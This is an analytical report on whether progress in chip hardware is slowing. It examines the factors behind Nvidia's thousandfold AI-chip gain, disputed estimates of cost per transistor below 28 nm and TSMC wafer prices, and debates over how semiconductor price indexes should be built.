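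### Nvidia's thousandfold decade

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations per second when running a neural network, and its H100 of 2022 could do 4,000 trillion. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk to chip engineers, Dally (2023) divided this roughly thousandfold gain into four factors, which he updated in 2024 to include Blackwell. The Next Platform, a trade publication, divides the original thousandfold gain differently.

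| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Alternative split, K20X to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 100, including sparsity |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | – |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Die size | – | 2 | – |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 1,000 |

The factors multiply to the totals, and the 4,800 they give for the B200 is close enough to the 5,000 that Dally claims. But the K20X's speed is for 32-bit numbers and the H100's is for 8-bit ones, so the two speeds aren't directly comparable.

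The disagreement over number formats comes from different ways of counting the saving. When numbers have a quarter of the bits, the same wires can carry four times as many. The circuit that multiplies them shrinks much more, because its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures for 45 nm circuits, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one uses 0.2, a ratio of 15.5. His factor of 16 fits the energy of the multiplication, while the factor of 4 fits the speed of finished chips, which roughly doubles each time the number of bits is halved.

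The instruction factor comes from doing more work per instruction. A processor has to fetch and decode each instruction and collect its inputs, which takes about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. If the instruction only multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third, the arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times as large. Newer Nvidia chips have an instruction that multiplies whole blocks of 8-bit numbers, which does 160 picojoules of arithmetic for the same 30 picojoules of overhead. Overhead is proportionally larger in ordinary processors. Dally cites one that uses 250 picojoules for an instruction to add two 16-bit numbers, although the addition itself takes 0.032 picojoules.

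Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's A100 and H100 can do twice as many operations per second if two of every four weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) are zero. Developers get this doubling only for models they have trimmed to fit the pattern.

The move from 28 nm to 5 nm manufacturing contributed a factor of 2.5, or about 10 percent a year. Transistor density rose far more over the same nodes. The factor is closer to the expected energy saving, since three generations of shrinking at a fixed voltage would cut the energy of a switching event to 0.34 of its former value, a gain of 2.9. Dally was probably counting the gain from a new process on a chip already limited by heat.

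Separate data from Epoch AI suggest that Dally's split understates ordinary progress. Plain 32-bit speed rose about 17-fold, from 3.9 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 67 trillion on the H100. Narrow formats, matrix instructions and sparsity contribute nothing to that rise, so they would account for the remaining factor of about 59, whereas Dally's factors for them multiply to 400. Much of the 17-fold rise presumably came from more arithmetic units on each chip and more power to run them.

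Power matters more in the 2024 version. Dally claims a gain of 5,000 in speed from the K20X to the B200 but only 1,250 in efficiency, so the power used per chip must have risen about fourfold. The gain he attributes to smaller number formats also slowed. Each of the two halvings from 32 bits to 8 gave a factor of four, but the halving from 8 bits to 4 gave only a factor of two.

### Which gains can continue

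Nvidia's newest chips already compute with 4-bit numbers, so at most two halvings remain before the one-bit limit, and Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further" in practice. Little energy is left to save on instructions either. In Dally's examples, instruction overhead fell from 95 percent of the energy to 16 percent, so eliminating the rest would save only that 16 percent.

Sparsity has room for further gains. NVIDIA's blog post *Wide Horizons* quotes Dally as saying "We're not done with sparsity". He wants networks with more zero weights, and chips that skip zeros in the intermediate results as well as in the weights. But each further doubling means removing half of the remaining weights, and removing too many makes a network less accurate.

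Dally expects sparsity, number formats and data movement together to make chips about ten times more efficient, and better and more specialised models to add another 10 to 100 times. An Nvidia test chip partly supports the tenfold hardware estimate. It performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, compared with about 9 trillion 8-bit operations for the H100. But half of its inputs were set to zero, and it ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its voltage range, where a chip has to run slowly.

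New manufacturing processes can still bring repeated gains, though unevenly. In Dally's slides, a 16-bit addition takes about 0.05 picojoules at 45 nm and 0.032 at 28 nm. The ratio, 0.64, is almost exactly what shrinking at a fixed voltage predicts. In the same slides, reading 32 bits from external memory takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying two 32-bit numbers, and new processes do less to reduce the energy used to move data.

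Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, state that a newer process improves logic much more than it improves wires and memory. They ran a small language model on Nvidia's B300 and compared the chip's energy use with the energy of the arithmetic alone, which they estimated from detailed simulations of 5 nm circuits. The B300 used 1,120 times as much energy as the arithmetic when serving one user and 391 times as much when serving sixteen. Halving the energy of the arithmetic, with nothing else changed, would save only about 0.13% even with sixteen users, so a new node that mainly improves arithmetic does very little for the user in such cases. Large models that serve many users at once would waste less energy. The researchers' company is designing a rival chip, not yet manufactured, that suits small models with few users.

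Improvements have also become harder to find. In the Nvidia blog post *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt reports Dally's view that each new processor now needs new ingredients to be invented, whereas engineers a generation ago could rely on the physics of smaller transistors.

Nvidia's thousandfold gain over a decade is equivalent to ten doublings. The 17-fold rise in 32-bit speed accounts for about four of them. The other six came from narrower number formats, matrix instructions and sparsity, most of which chip designers can't repeat. Projecting the same gain over another decade therefore assumes that engineers will find six more doublings from other sources.

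Projecting the 32-bit series instead gives growth of about 33 percent a year per chip. That is nearly twice the rate at which Intel's desktop processors improved on integer tests after 2005, and the growth continued for ten years after transistors stopped getting much cheaper. This favours the closed-routes reading. But some of the growth came from larger chips that use more power, so the rate overstates what research achieved.

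## Estimates of manufacturing cost per transistor below 28 nm

Chipmakers keep the cost of processing a wafer secret, so few of the numbers behind the claim that transistors stopped getting cheaper at 28 nm come from them. Most estimates rely on consultants' models, slides for investors and engineers, and press reports of what TSMC charges. These estimates differ on whether cost per transistor has risen since 2012, stayed flat or kept falling slowly.

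### What a transistor costs

Flamm writes the cost of a transistor as the product of two quantities:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

Suppose a wafer costs $2,800 to process and has 70,000 square millimetres of silicon, 80 percent of which ends up in working chips. This good silicon costs $2,800 / 56,000, or 5 cents per square millimetre. If each square millimetre holds 10 million transistors, a billion transistors cost $5.

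A new node that halves the area per transistor cuts this to $2.50 if good silicon still costs 5 cents. Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years, and a cost that halves every three years falls by 21 percent a year. Nodes then began to arrive every two years, which raised the rate of decline to 29 percent. Flamm's range of 20 to 30 percent comes from these two rates.

The assumption of a steady processing cost was only roughly true. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose 5.5 percent a year between 1983 and 1998. Factories also produced fewer defective chips, so the cost of usable silicon rose more slowly.

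Transistors can stop getting cheaper while still shrinking. For example, if density doubles and the cost of a given area of working silicon also doubles, from 5 cents to 10, a billion transistors still cost $5.

### Why each node saved less

Processing costs began to rise faster. William Holt, who ran manufacturing at Intel, attributes the increase to more complex processing, more advanced tools and more steps (Holt 2016, in *Moore's Law*). Some of the extra steps came from printing. The patterns had become too fine for the light that printed them, so chipmakers had to print a single layer in several passes. EUV lithography later removed some of these passes, but Tom's Hardware puts the price of one EUV machine at around $200 million and expects the 2 nm node to need more EUV steps than 3 nm did (*TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*).

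The industry used to offset such increases by moving to larger wafers. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, and many manufacturing steps treat the whole wafer at once. In figures Intel released in 2012, cost per transistor fell by about half from 180 to 130 nm and again from 90 to 65 nm, but by 68 percent from 130 to 90 nm, when Intel also moved from 200 to 300 mm wafers. If shrinking alone would have halved the cost there too, the larger wafer saved roughly another third. The industry never moved to 450 mm wafers, which would have increased the area by another factor of 2.25.

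Density also stopped doubling at each node. By Intel's figures, area per transistor fell 38 percent per node from 130 nm to 22 nm, which raises density only 1.6 times. Flamm attributes the shortfall mainly to wiring, which took up more room as processors became more complicated. TSMC promises little more than 1.15 times the density of 3 nm at 2 nm.

On-chip memory now also limits density. Processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM, which stores each bit in two small circuits that hold each other in their current state. Dayo, Liu and colleagues explain in *The Future of Memory* (2025) that the two circuits have to match closely, which manufacturing variation makes difficult as transistors approach atomic dimensions. Logic circuits tolerate more variation because each stage restores the signal to a clean one or zero. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, says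 SRAM stopped shrinking at the 5 nm node.

If memory takes up 40 percent of a chip and stays the same size while the logic halves, the chip shrinks to 70 percent of its old area and density rises by a factor of 1.43. Memory now takes up 57 percent of the chip, so if the logic halves again, density rises by a factor of only 1.27. The gain gets smaller with each node even though the logic halves each time.

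Designers can avoid part of this cost by splitting a chip into several dies and making only some of them on the newest node. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* gives AMD's Ryzen and Intel's Meteor Lake processors as examples, but notes that such designs tend to use more power and need expensive packaging.

DRAM, the computer's main memory, stores charge in deep, narrow capacitors that are expensive to etch. Dayo and colleagues report that newer nodes make the cells smaller but no cheaper. Cost per byte has been flat for more than a decade. The group, which includes H.-S. Philip Wong, a Stanford engineer who rejects the idea that device technology is over, concludes that memory scaling "has effectively ended". They recommend stacking memory on top of processors, which saves time and energy but doesn't by itself make a byte cheaper.

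### The claim that costs stopped falling at 28 nm

In *28 nm*, Or-Bach (2014) argued that chipmakers could still make transistors smaller but no longer cheaper, and that in most cases the same chip would cost more at a newer node. He called 28 nm the last node of Moore's law, using the term to mean the fall in cost per component rather than the growth in components per chip. His company promotes stacking as an alternative to shrinking, so he had a commercial interest in the claim.

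*Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Or-Bach, 2016) added estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) of the cost of a logic gate, a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation. In the IBS table, this cost rose with each generation of FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that most chipmakers adopted below 28 nm. IBS presented the table at an event for FD-SOI, a competing type of transistor. In a slide shown that year, Samsung also named 28 nm as the node with the lowest cost per transistor.

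In 2015, according to Flamm, Samsung's director of foundry marketing told a reporter that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising. Samsung was selling 14 nm production at the time, so the statement did not help its business.

GlobalFoundries, another contract manufacturer, published a chart of its own transistor manufacturing costs in 2015. Flamm finds it compatible with a chart from Handel Jones of IBS in which costs rise below 28 nm. The IBS chart probably includes the customer's costs for chip design and printing masks, which the foundry's figures would leave out. GlobalFoundries was optimistic about some nodes, but it expected 10 nm to be as disappointing as 20 nm and planned to go straight to 7 nm.

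The most recent of these estimates comes from a 2023 talk by Milind Shah of Google at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a conference for transistor engineers. According to Tom's Hardware, his chart shows the cost of 100 million gates, relative to 28 nm, staying flat or rising after that node. Or-Bach reports Shah as saying that each node used to cut the cost to about 0.7 of its previous level, but that this ended at 28 nm and costs had been flat since. Google designs AI chips and pays others to make them, so Shah was probably describing a customer's costs.

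Greg Yeric of the processor designer ARM had challenged such charts at the same conference in 2015. According to McLellan (2016), in *Moore's Law at 50*, Yeric said that all the graphs showing rising costs came from a single IBS report, which relied on a model. Foundries publish no price lists to check it against. Yeric added that forecasters tend to read too much into early data from a new node and underestimate how far costs fall as a factory gains experience. Much of the worry was about printing, and he expected the next generation of printing machines to be 50 percent faster.

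If Yeric was right, the many charts circulating by 2015 amount to one piece of evidence. His objection doesn't apply to Samsung's admission or to Nvidia and AMD's decision to skip a node. It also has less force against Shah's chart, because by 2023 the 16 nm and 7 nm nodes were several years old and their costs had had time to fall. But neither Or-Bach nor Tom's Hardware reports where Shah got his cost figures, so those may come from a model too.

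### Intel's two histories

Intel told investors that its transistors were still getting cheaper. It published cost charts in 2012 and 2015, and Flamm digitised both and rescaled the costs so that the 90 nm node equals 100.

| Node | First Intel product | Cost per transistor, 2012 chart | Cost per transistor, 2015 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 100 | 100 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 49 | 71 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 28 | 50 |
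| 32 nm | 2010 | 18 | 36 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 11 | 26 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | – | 16 |

Between 90 nm and 22 nm, cost per transistor fell to a ninth of its starting value in the 2012 chart, but only to about a quarter in the 2015 chart. Intel had been making 90 nm chips for eight years by 2012, so new information about actual costs can hardly explain such a large revision.

Flamm thinks Intel changed its definition of density. It had previously used the transistor counts and areas of finished chips, and apparently switched to a theoretical measure that leaves out the extra space that wiring needs. This may be right, but it doesn't obviously explain why costs fall more slowly in the 2015 chart, since leaving out a growing amount of space should make them appear to fall faster.

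Flamm also suspects that Intel took the 38 percent fall in area per transistor from a long-run trend instead of measuring it, because the figure is identical at five nodes in a row.

The two charts differ on whether the decline in cost per transistor slowed. In the 2012 version, the cost falls by around 30 percent a year until the 45 nm node and by 18 percent a year after it, so the slowdown starts before 28 nm. In the 2015 version, it falls by 12 to 18 percent a year up to 22 nm and by 19 percent a year at 14 nm. The 2015 version also implies that each node cut the cost to about 0.7 of its previous level, which matches the old norm in Shah's slide.

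The 2015 figures include both quantities in Flamm's formula. Processing a given area cost 9 percent more at 90 nm than at 130 nm, about 15 percent more at each of the next few nodes, and 29 percent more at 14 nm than at 22 nm. Transistors still got cheaper at 14 nm because the area of each one fell by more than half. Holt credits fin-shaped transistors and printing layers in several passes. He repeated in 2016 that the historical trend in cost per transistor was continuing, and claimed a 60,000-fold fall in price per transistor since Intel's first microprocessor. Over about 43 years, that is 23 percent a year, within Flamm's range.

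The delay of Intel's next node undermined this optimism, even if the company's cost figures were correct. Intel projected that transistors would cost 41 percent less at 10 nm than at 14 nm, but the node took around five years to arrive instead of two, which reduces the saving to about 10 percent a year. Estimates that compare one node with the next leave out this part of the slowdown.

### Production volume

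Flamm thinks the most likely reason Intel and its competitors reported different trends is that they made different numbers of each chip, although he allows that Intel may have had better technology.

The difference comes mainly from masks, the stencils that carry the pattern for each layer. A chip design needs a full set however many copies the factory makes. In 2001, a set for the 130 nm node cost $450,000 to $700,000, while processing a wafer cost $2,500 to $4,000. At 14 nm, a set cost $10 million to $18 million. Flamm applies Intel's index to the 2001 wafer costs and gets $6,225 to $9,960 per wafer, so mask costs rose much faster than processing costs.

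A company that uses 5,000 wafers for one design pays $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer for 14 nm masks. At 130 nm, masks for the same run would have cost $90 to $140 per wafer. With only 500 wafers, the 14 nm masks would cost at least $20,000 per wafer, more than the processing. Intel shipped perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014 and sold scores of different models from a single design, so masks added little to the cost of each chip.

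Yeric's calculations gave a similar result. Cost per transistor kept falling at a good pace for a product that sold 100 million units, but was much flatter for one that sold 300,000.

This would explain why many companies with small orders stayed with older nodes. Flamm cites a forecast that capacity for 200 mm wafers, which the most advanced factories had abandoned more than a decade earlier, would grow almost 20 percent by 2020. For companies with small orders, transistors had stopped getting cheaper because of the fixed cost of masks and design, which large buyers hardly notice. AI models and data centres depend on chips that sell in large numbers, so a chart that spreads this fixed cost over a small run exaggerates the stall for AI.

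### From 3 nm to 2 nm

Wafer prices are another way to estimate the trend. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, which vary by customer and order size, but reporters in Taiwan and elsewhere often get figures from customers and suppliers.

Most reports put a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000, but they disagree about the price of a 3 nm wafer. According to TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025), EE Times put a 3 nm wafer at around $20,000 and reported a rumour that 2 nm would cost at least 50% more, while Investor.com's supply-chain sources gave $25,000 to $27,000 for 3 nm and dismissed the rumour. Tom's Hardware had earlier given about $18,500 for 3 nm. Dividing the ratio of the 2 nm wafer price to each 3 nm price by TSMC's density gain of 1.15 gives the change in price per transistor.

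| 3 nm wafer | 2 nm wafer | Increase in wafer price | Change in price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,500 | $30,000 | 62% | +41% |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | 50% | +30% |
| $25,000 | $30,000 | 20% | +4% |
| $27,000 | $30,000 | 11% | −3% |

Moving from 3 nm to 2 nm makes transistors cheaper if a 3 nm wafer costs more than about $26,100, and more expensive if it costs less. The 3 nm wafer price was still disputed in July 2026, when Digital Trends' *TSMC might set up a price hike* put it at $19,500.

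The calculation assumes that the same share of each wafer ends up in working chips. New nodes usually start with more defects, so early 2 nm transistors were probably somewhat more expensive than the table suggests. However, Tom's Hardware reports that 2 nm transistors are 10 to 15 percent faster than 3 nm ones at the same power. If a buyer can use all of that speed, a 4 percent increase per transistor becomes a fall of 5 to 9 percent per unit of computing, while a 30 percent increase becomes a rise of 13 to 19 percent.

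TSMC's planned A16 node, which follows 2 nm, may be harder to justify on cost. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* repeats a rumour that an A16 wafer will cost $45,000. At that price, A16 would have to be 50% denser than 2 nm to match the price per transistor of a $30,000 2 nm wafer.

### Nvidia's chips at 28 nm and 4 nm

A difference of a few thousand dollars per wafer matters less in a comparison over a longer period. Measuring density on finished chips also helps, because foundries' advertised densities are based on tighter layouts than most products achieve.

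Dally's thousandfold gain runs from Nvidia's K20X of 2012 to its H100 of 2022. The K20X, made at 28 nm, has 7.1 billion transistors on about 550 square millimetres, or 12.9 million per square millimetre. The H100, made on TSMC's 4 nm process, a version of its 5 nm node, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or 98.3 million per square millimetre. Density therefore rose by a factor of about 7.6.

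Tom's Hardware puts a wafer at 4 or 5 nm at around $15,000. The price of a 28 nm wafer is harder to establish. The website Live in the Future gives $3,000 for 2011, compiled from press reports and industry estimates, some from IBS. At these prices, a billion transistors cost about $3.29 on the K20X and $2.16 on the H100, before allowing for defects. The cost fell by about a third in ten years, or 4 percent a year. US consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter in the same period, so the cost roughly halved after inflation.

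The $3,000 figure for a 28 nm wafer is weak, but the H100's transistors would still be cheaper than the K20X's unless that wafer had cost less than about $2,000. Shah's flat cost per transistor and the decline found here may both be correct. If 28 nm wafers became cheaper as the factories aged, a customer choosing between the two nodes in 2023 could have found the older node's transistors just as cheap, even though transistors in new chips cost less than those in new chips a decade earlier.

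Another set of TSMC prices, published by Stratechery, gives nearly the same rate. It implies that price per transistor fell about 14 percent a year from 2004 to 2011 and just under 4 percent a year from 2011 to 2020. The two calculations may share some price data, so they may not be fully independent.

Advertised densities give a more favourable result. Live in the Future reports an 11-fold rise in density between 28 nm and 5 nm, which more than halves the cost per transistor. The density of Nvidia's chips rose only 7.6-fold. Memory and wiring probably account for much of the difference, since neither shrinks as fast as logic.

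Little of an AI chip's price depends on the wafer, as the H100 also shows. A 300 mm wafer has room for around 60 dies of the H100's size, so each die costs about $250 at $15,000 per wafer, or somewhat more after discarding faulty ones. An H100 sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and the rest of that price pays for memory, packaging, design and Nvidia's profit. If the wafer price doubled, the chip would cost Nvidia a few hundred dollars more. So cost per transistor could stall for some years without much effect on computing per dollar for AI, as long as Nvidia had other ways to make its chips faster.

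### Cost, price and TSMC's margin

The cost of making a wafer reflects the results of chip research more closely than its price does, and the gap between the two has been widening. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that TSMC's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose from 59.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 66.4 percent a year later. Production costs therefore fell from 40.5 to 33.6 cents per dollar of sales. If the cost of making a wafer had not changed, a 20 percent price increase could have produced that shift, though fuller factories and a different mix of products may also have contributed.

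Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports TSMC sales of $46.7 billion and shipments of 4.476 million wafers for the same quarter. Revenue averaged about $10,400 per wafer across all nodes, of which roughly $3,500 covered production. Some of the revenue comes from services such as packaging, so the average price of a wafer is a little lower.

These margins cover the whole company, and individual nodes differ. TSMC's margin fell slightly from the previous quarter because it was shipping more 2 nm wafers, which already made up 8 percent of sales. New nodes are expensive to run at first because the equipment is new and more of the chips are faulty. Suppose TSMC keeps 65 percent of the price of a $26,000 3 nm wafer but only 50 percent of the price of a $30,000 2 nm wafer. Price per transistor is then almost the same at both nodes, but manufacturing cost per transistor is 43 percent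 higher at 2 nm. The true margins are unknown, but the example shows that price per transistor can stay flat while cost rises in a node's first year. Yeric's point about factories learning suggests that much of such an increase would be temporary.

Later price increases make the separation harder. TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that TSMC would raise prices at 5 nm and below for four years in a row, starting with 3 to 5 percent in January 2026. By July 2026, Nikkei Asia's sources expected broader TSMC increases of 5 to 10 percent from the start of 2027, including up to 10 percent at 28 nm, according to The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* reported that foundries were telling chip designers to expect increases of 10 to more than 20 percent.

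A customer who stays at the same node will therefore pay more per transistor in 2027 than in 2026. The difficulty of shrinking transistors does not explain an increase at 28 nm, where TSMC solved the engineering problems fifteen years ago. Nikkei's sources attributed TSMC's increases to materials, equipment and overseas factories. According to TrendForce, AMD has said that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost 5 to 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. Demand for AI chips has also kept the advanced factories full, which gives customers little room to bargain. Economists who used wafer prices from these years to measure technical progress in a growth model would wrongly attribute the effects of a shortage to a failure of research.

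### A slower fall, with an uncertain last step

Evidence from finished chips and wafer prices suggests that cost per transistor kept falling after 28 nm, but much more slowly. Price per transistor fell by around 4 percent a year between 28 nm and the 5 nm generation. TSMC's margins don't explain most of the slowdown. Even if its margin had risen from 50 to 60 percent of the wafer price over that decade, manufacturing cost per transistor would have fallen by only about 6 percent a year.

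The claim that cost per transistor stopped falling or rose holds in narrower cases. Companies with small orders pay more per transistor at newer nodes when masks and design are included. Price per transistor was also flat or rising between 3 nm and 2 nm, depending on which 3 nm price is right. If it rose by 30 percent, that would undo most of the fall since 28 nm in nominal dollars. It is too early to tell whether a lasting rise has begun, because 2 nm is still new and its prices reflect a shortage.

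The size of the slowdown depends on which earlier rate is used for comparison. Intel's 2015 chart shows actual costs falling by 12 to 18 percent a year before 2012, and the TSMC series fell 14 percent a year over a similar period. The 4 percent annual decline after 2011 is a little over a quarter of the earlier TSMC rate. It looks like a near-total halt next to Flamm's 20 to 30 percent a year, but those rates assume that area halves at each node and processing costs stay level.

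The lost progress in cost per transistor is still large, and it fits the diminishing-returns reading for this one measure. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) reached a similar judgement in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, published in January 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. They write that improvement in scaling, power and chip cost has become very slow, and that very large research efforts now bring small gains. But part of the lost progress came from the missing 450 mm wafer, which would have brought a one-time saving of perhaps a third, and part came from longer gaps between nodes. The most persistent causes are the growing number of processing steps and the memory cells that no longer shrink, because both reduce the saving at every new node.

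## Chip price indexes

Chip prices are a separate check on the estimates of cost per transistor, because economists can build a price index from published price lists without knowing what a wafer or mask costs. If transistors stopped getting much cheaper after 2012, the price of a chip of a given quality should have stopped falling quickly too.

This check works best where competition is strong. Flamm begins with the textbook case, in which sellers pass on all their cost savings to buyers. In that case, if transistors cost 20 to 30 percent less to make each year, the price of chips of a given quality should fall at least that fast. A seller without serious rivals can keep part of the savings, so its prices may fall more slowly than its costs.

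### Matched-model and hedonic indexes

A price index has to separate changes in price from changes in quality. A matched-model index does this by comparing each product only with itself. It measures the average price change between two periods among products on sale in both.

A matched-model index fails when a seller leaves existing prices alone and offers better value only through new models. Adams and Sawyer (2024) give an example in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*. Intel introduced its i5-6400 processor at $182 in 2015 and replaced it in early 2017 with the i5-7400 at the same price. The new chip ran at 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7 GHz and otherwise had much the same specifications. Neither chip's price changed, so the index shows no change, even though buyers got an 11 percent faster clock for the same money.

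A hedonic index compares different chips by estimating how much buyers pay for quality, and the price decline it measures depends on that estimate. If clock speed is the only quality that matters and price rises in proportion to it, a 3.0 GHz chip would have cost $202 at 2015 prices. It actually cost $182, so the quality-adjusted price fell 10 percent. If buyers instead pay 2 percent more for each extra 1 percent of speed, the same chip would have cost $225 at 2015 prices, and the quality-adjusted price fell 19 percent.

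### Processor prices

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the producer price index, which tracks the prices that producers receive. Flamm calculates that its microprocessor series fell about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s and almost as fast from then until the end of 2004. The decline slowed to 38 percent a year between 2005 and 2007, 11 percent between late 2007 and late 2011, and 3 percent from then until early 2015. The Bureau stopped publishing the series in April 2015, apparently to protect confidential data.

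Flamm also built his own indexes from Intel's price lists for desktop processors sold in trays of 1,000. His hedonic version adjusts for characteristics such as clock speed, on-chip memory and power use. The retail column uses the lowest prices that a website found among internet retailers.

| Period | Flamm's hedonic index, fall per year | Flamm's matched-model index | Producer price index | Retail prices, matched-model |
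|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1998–Oct 2001 | 73% | 65% | 58% | – |
| Oct 2001–Feb 2004 | 50% | 48% | 47% | 34% |
| Feb 2004–Jan 2006 | 14% | 11% | 25% | 11% |
| Jan 2006–Jan 2009 | 37% | 32% | 29% | 24% |
| Jan 2009–Nov 2010 | 14% | 6% | 23% | 11% |
| Nov 2010–July 2014 | 3% | 2% | 4% | – |

Price declines slowed in all of these series, but not gradually. On Flamm's indexes, prices fell much more slowly from 2004, when clock speeds stalled, then quickly again after Intel had moved to multi-core designs, and hardly at all after 2010. The first slowdown and the recovery seem to reflect the end of gains from higher clock speeds and the start of gains from additional cores.

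The second slowdown is harder to attribute to technology. It began before the 28 nm generation had ended, and Intel's own charts show cost per transistor falling 13 to 19 percent a year between 2010 and 2014. Either costs fell less than Intel claimed or Intel kept most of the saving. Flamm thinks both are possible. He notes that Intel began a determined effort to raise its profit margins around 2010, when its rival AMD had become much weaker.

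### Memory and foundry wafers

Quality adjustment matters less for memory chips, because buyers mainly care how many bits they get. Flamm collected official indexes from South Korea, whose companies make most of the world's DRAM, and from Japan, and converted them to dollars where necessary.

| Index | 2005–2011, change per year | 2011–2016, change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Korean DRAM, export prices | −38% | +2% |
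| Korean DRAM, producer prices | −31% | −1% |
| Korean flash memory, export prices | −27% | −13% |
| Korean flash memory, producer prices | −29% | −6% |
| Japanese memory, producer prices | −29% | −14% |

The DRAM figures are consistent with the engineering evidence of a flat cost per byte, but weaker competition could also explain some of the change. Japan's DRAM makers had left the business, and Europe's last one had filed for bankruptcy in 2009. By 2011 three companies had 80 to 90 percent of world sales.

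Flamm reports a quality-adjusted index, by the economists Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, of the prices chip designers paid foundries for finished wafers. Its yearly decline slowed from 16 percent in 2005 to 8 percent in 2010, though not quite steadily. The index fell 11 percent in 2006, 12 percent in both 2007 and 2008, and 9 percent in 2009. It ends two years before Nvidia and others began to complain about costs at the node after 28 nm, so it can't be used to test those complaints.

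### Did the processor indexes miss the gains?

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that processor prices kept falling quickly. In their account, Intel changed how it set its list prices, and the official index measured that change instead of technical progress.

Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year. It did so for only about 60 percent of the chips introduced between 2004 and 2009, and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. This change in pricing alone would flatten a matched-model index. Sawyer and So, two economists at the Bureau, also attribute the official index's slowdown after 2009 to a major producer's change in pricing in their 2017 draft, *A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors*.

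Byrne and his co-authors offer two explanations for the flat prices and can't tell which is right. Intel may have given large customers growing discounts on older chips without changing the list price. Or it may have charged the list price, in which case few people would have bought the older chips once better ones cost the same. Either way, the list price of an old chip is a poor guide to what buyers typically paid, so they use only the first four quarterly prices of each chip.

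Their other departure from Flamm is to measure quality by a chip's score on the SPEC tests instead of by its technical characteristics. For each pair of neighbouring years they fit the equation

ln P = a + b × ln S + d

where P is the price, S is the SPEC score, and d is included only in the second year. The coefficient b is the premium for performance, and d is the change in price at a given performance. If d is −0.45, for example, a chip with the same score costs e^−0.45, or 0.64, times what it did a year earlier.

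Byrne and colleagues also ran versions with all prices and with technical characteristics, which show how much each choice matters.

| Index | 2000–2004, fall per year | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC scores, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Characteristics, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Characteristics, all prices | 41% | 25% | 12% |
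| Producer price index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

Leaving out older chips' prices raises the estimated fall in chip prices between 2009 and 2013 from 27 to 42 percent a year if quality is measured by SPEC scores, but only from 12 to 14 percent if it is measured by chip characteristics. Most of the disagreement with Flamm therefore comes from how to measure quality, since replacing characteristics with SPEC scores raises the estimate from 14 to 42 percent when older chips' prices are left out. However, the official index looks wrong because of the argument about Intel's list prices.

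The version based on chip characteristics gives a low figure because it depends heavily on clock speed, which had stalled. It shows chip quality hardly rising after 2004 and not rising at all between 2010 and 2013. But SPEC scores on tests that run several tasks at once grew 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Byrne and his co-authors find it implausible that these gains were unreal or that buyers didn't value them.

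### Flamm's objections

Flamm used retail prices to test whether Intel was giving discounts that its list prices didn't show. If list prices had stopped reflecting market prices after 2006, the relationship between list and retail prices should have changed, especially for older chips. He compared the two for 163 processor models between 2000 and 2010 and found no change. Byrne and his co-authors reply that retail shops serve small buyers, and that Intel could have charged them the list price while giving computer makers a discount. Flamm expects retail prices to move with the prices computer makers pay, because computer makers sell surplus chips to distributors and buy from them when supplies are short. But his retail data end just as Intel's prices were becoming most rigid.

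Flamm also objects to using SPEC scores alone. Clock speed, cores, on-chip memory and the chip's design family together predict 99 percent of the variation in scores, so he thinks the scores add little information. A chip's characteristics also affect what it costs to make, and buyers care about features that SPEC doesn't test, such as built-in graphics and low power use. Flamm reports that Sawyer and So found that statistical tests reject leaving out the other characteristics, and that including them makes the estimated recent price falls much smaller.

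This objection also has a weakness, because the 99 percent fit depends on a separate term for each design family. A price equation that holds the design family constant removes the gain from a better design, and one that leaves the family out misses that gain too. In both cases, a new design that works faster at the same clock speed tends not to count as higher quality.

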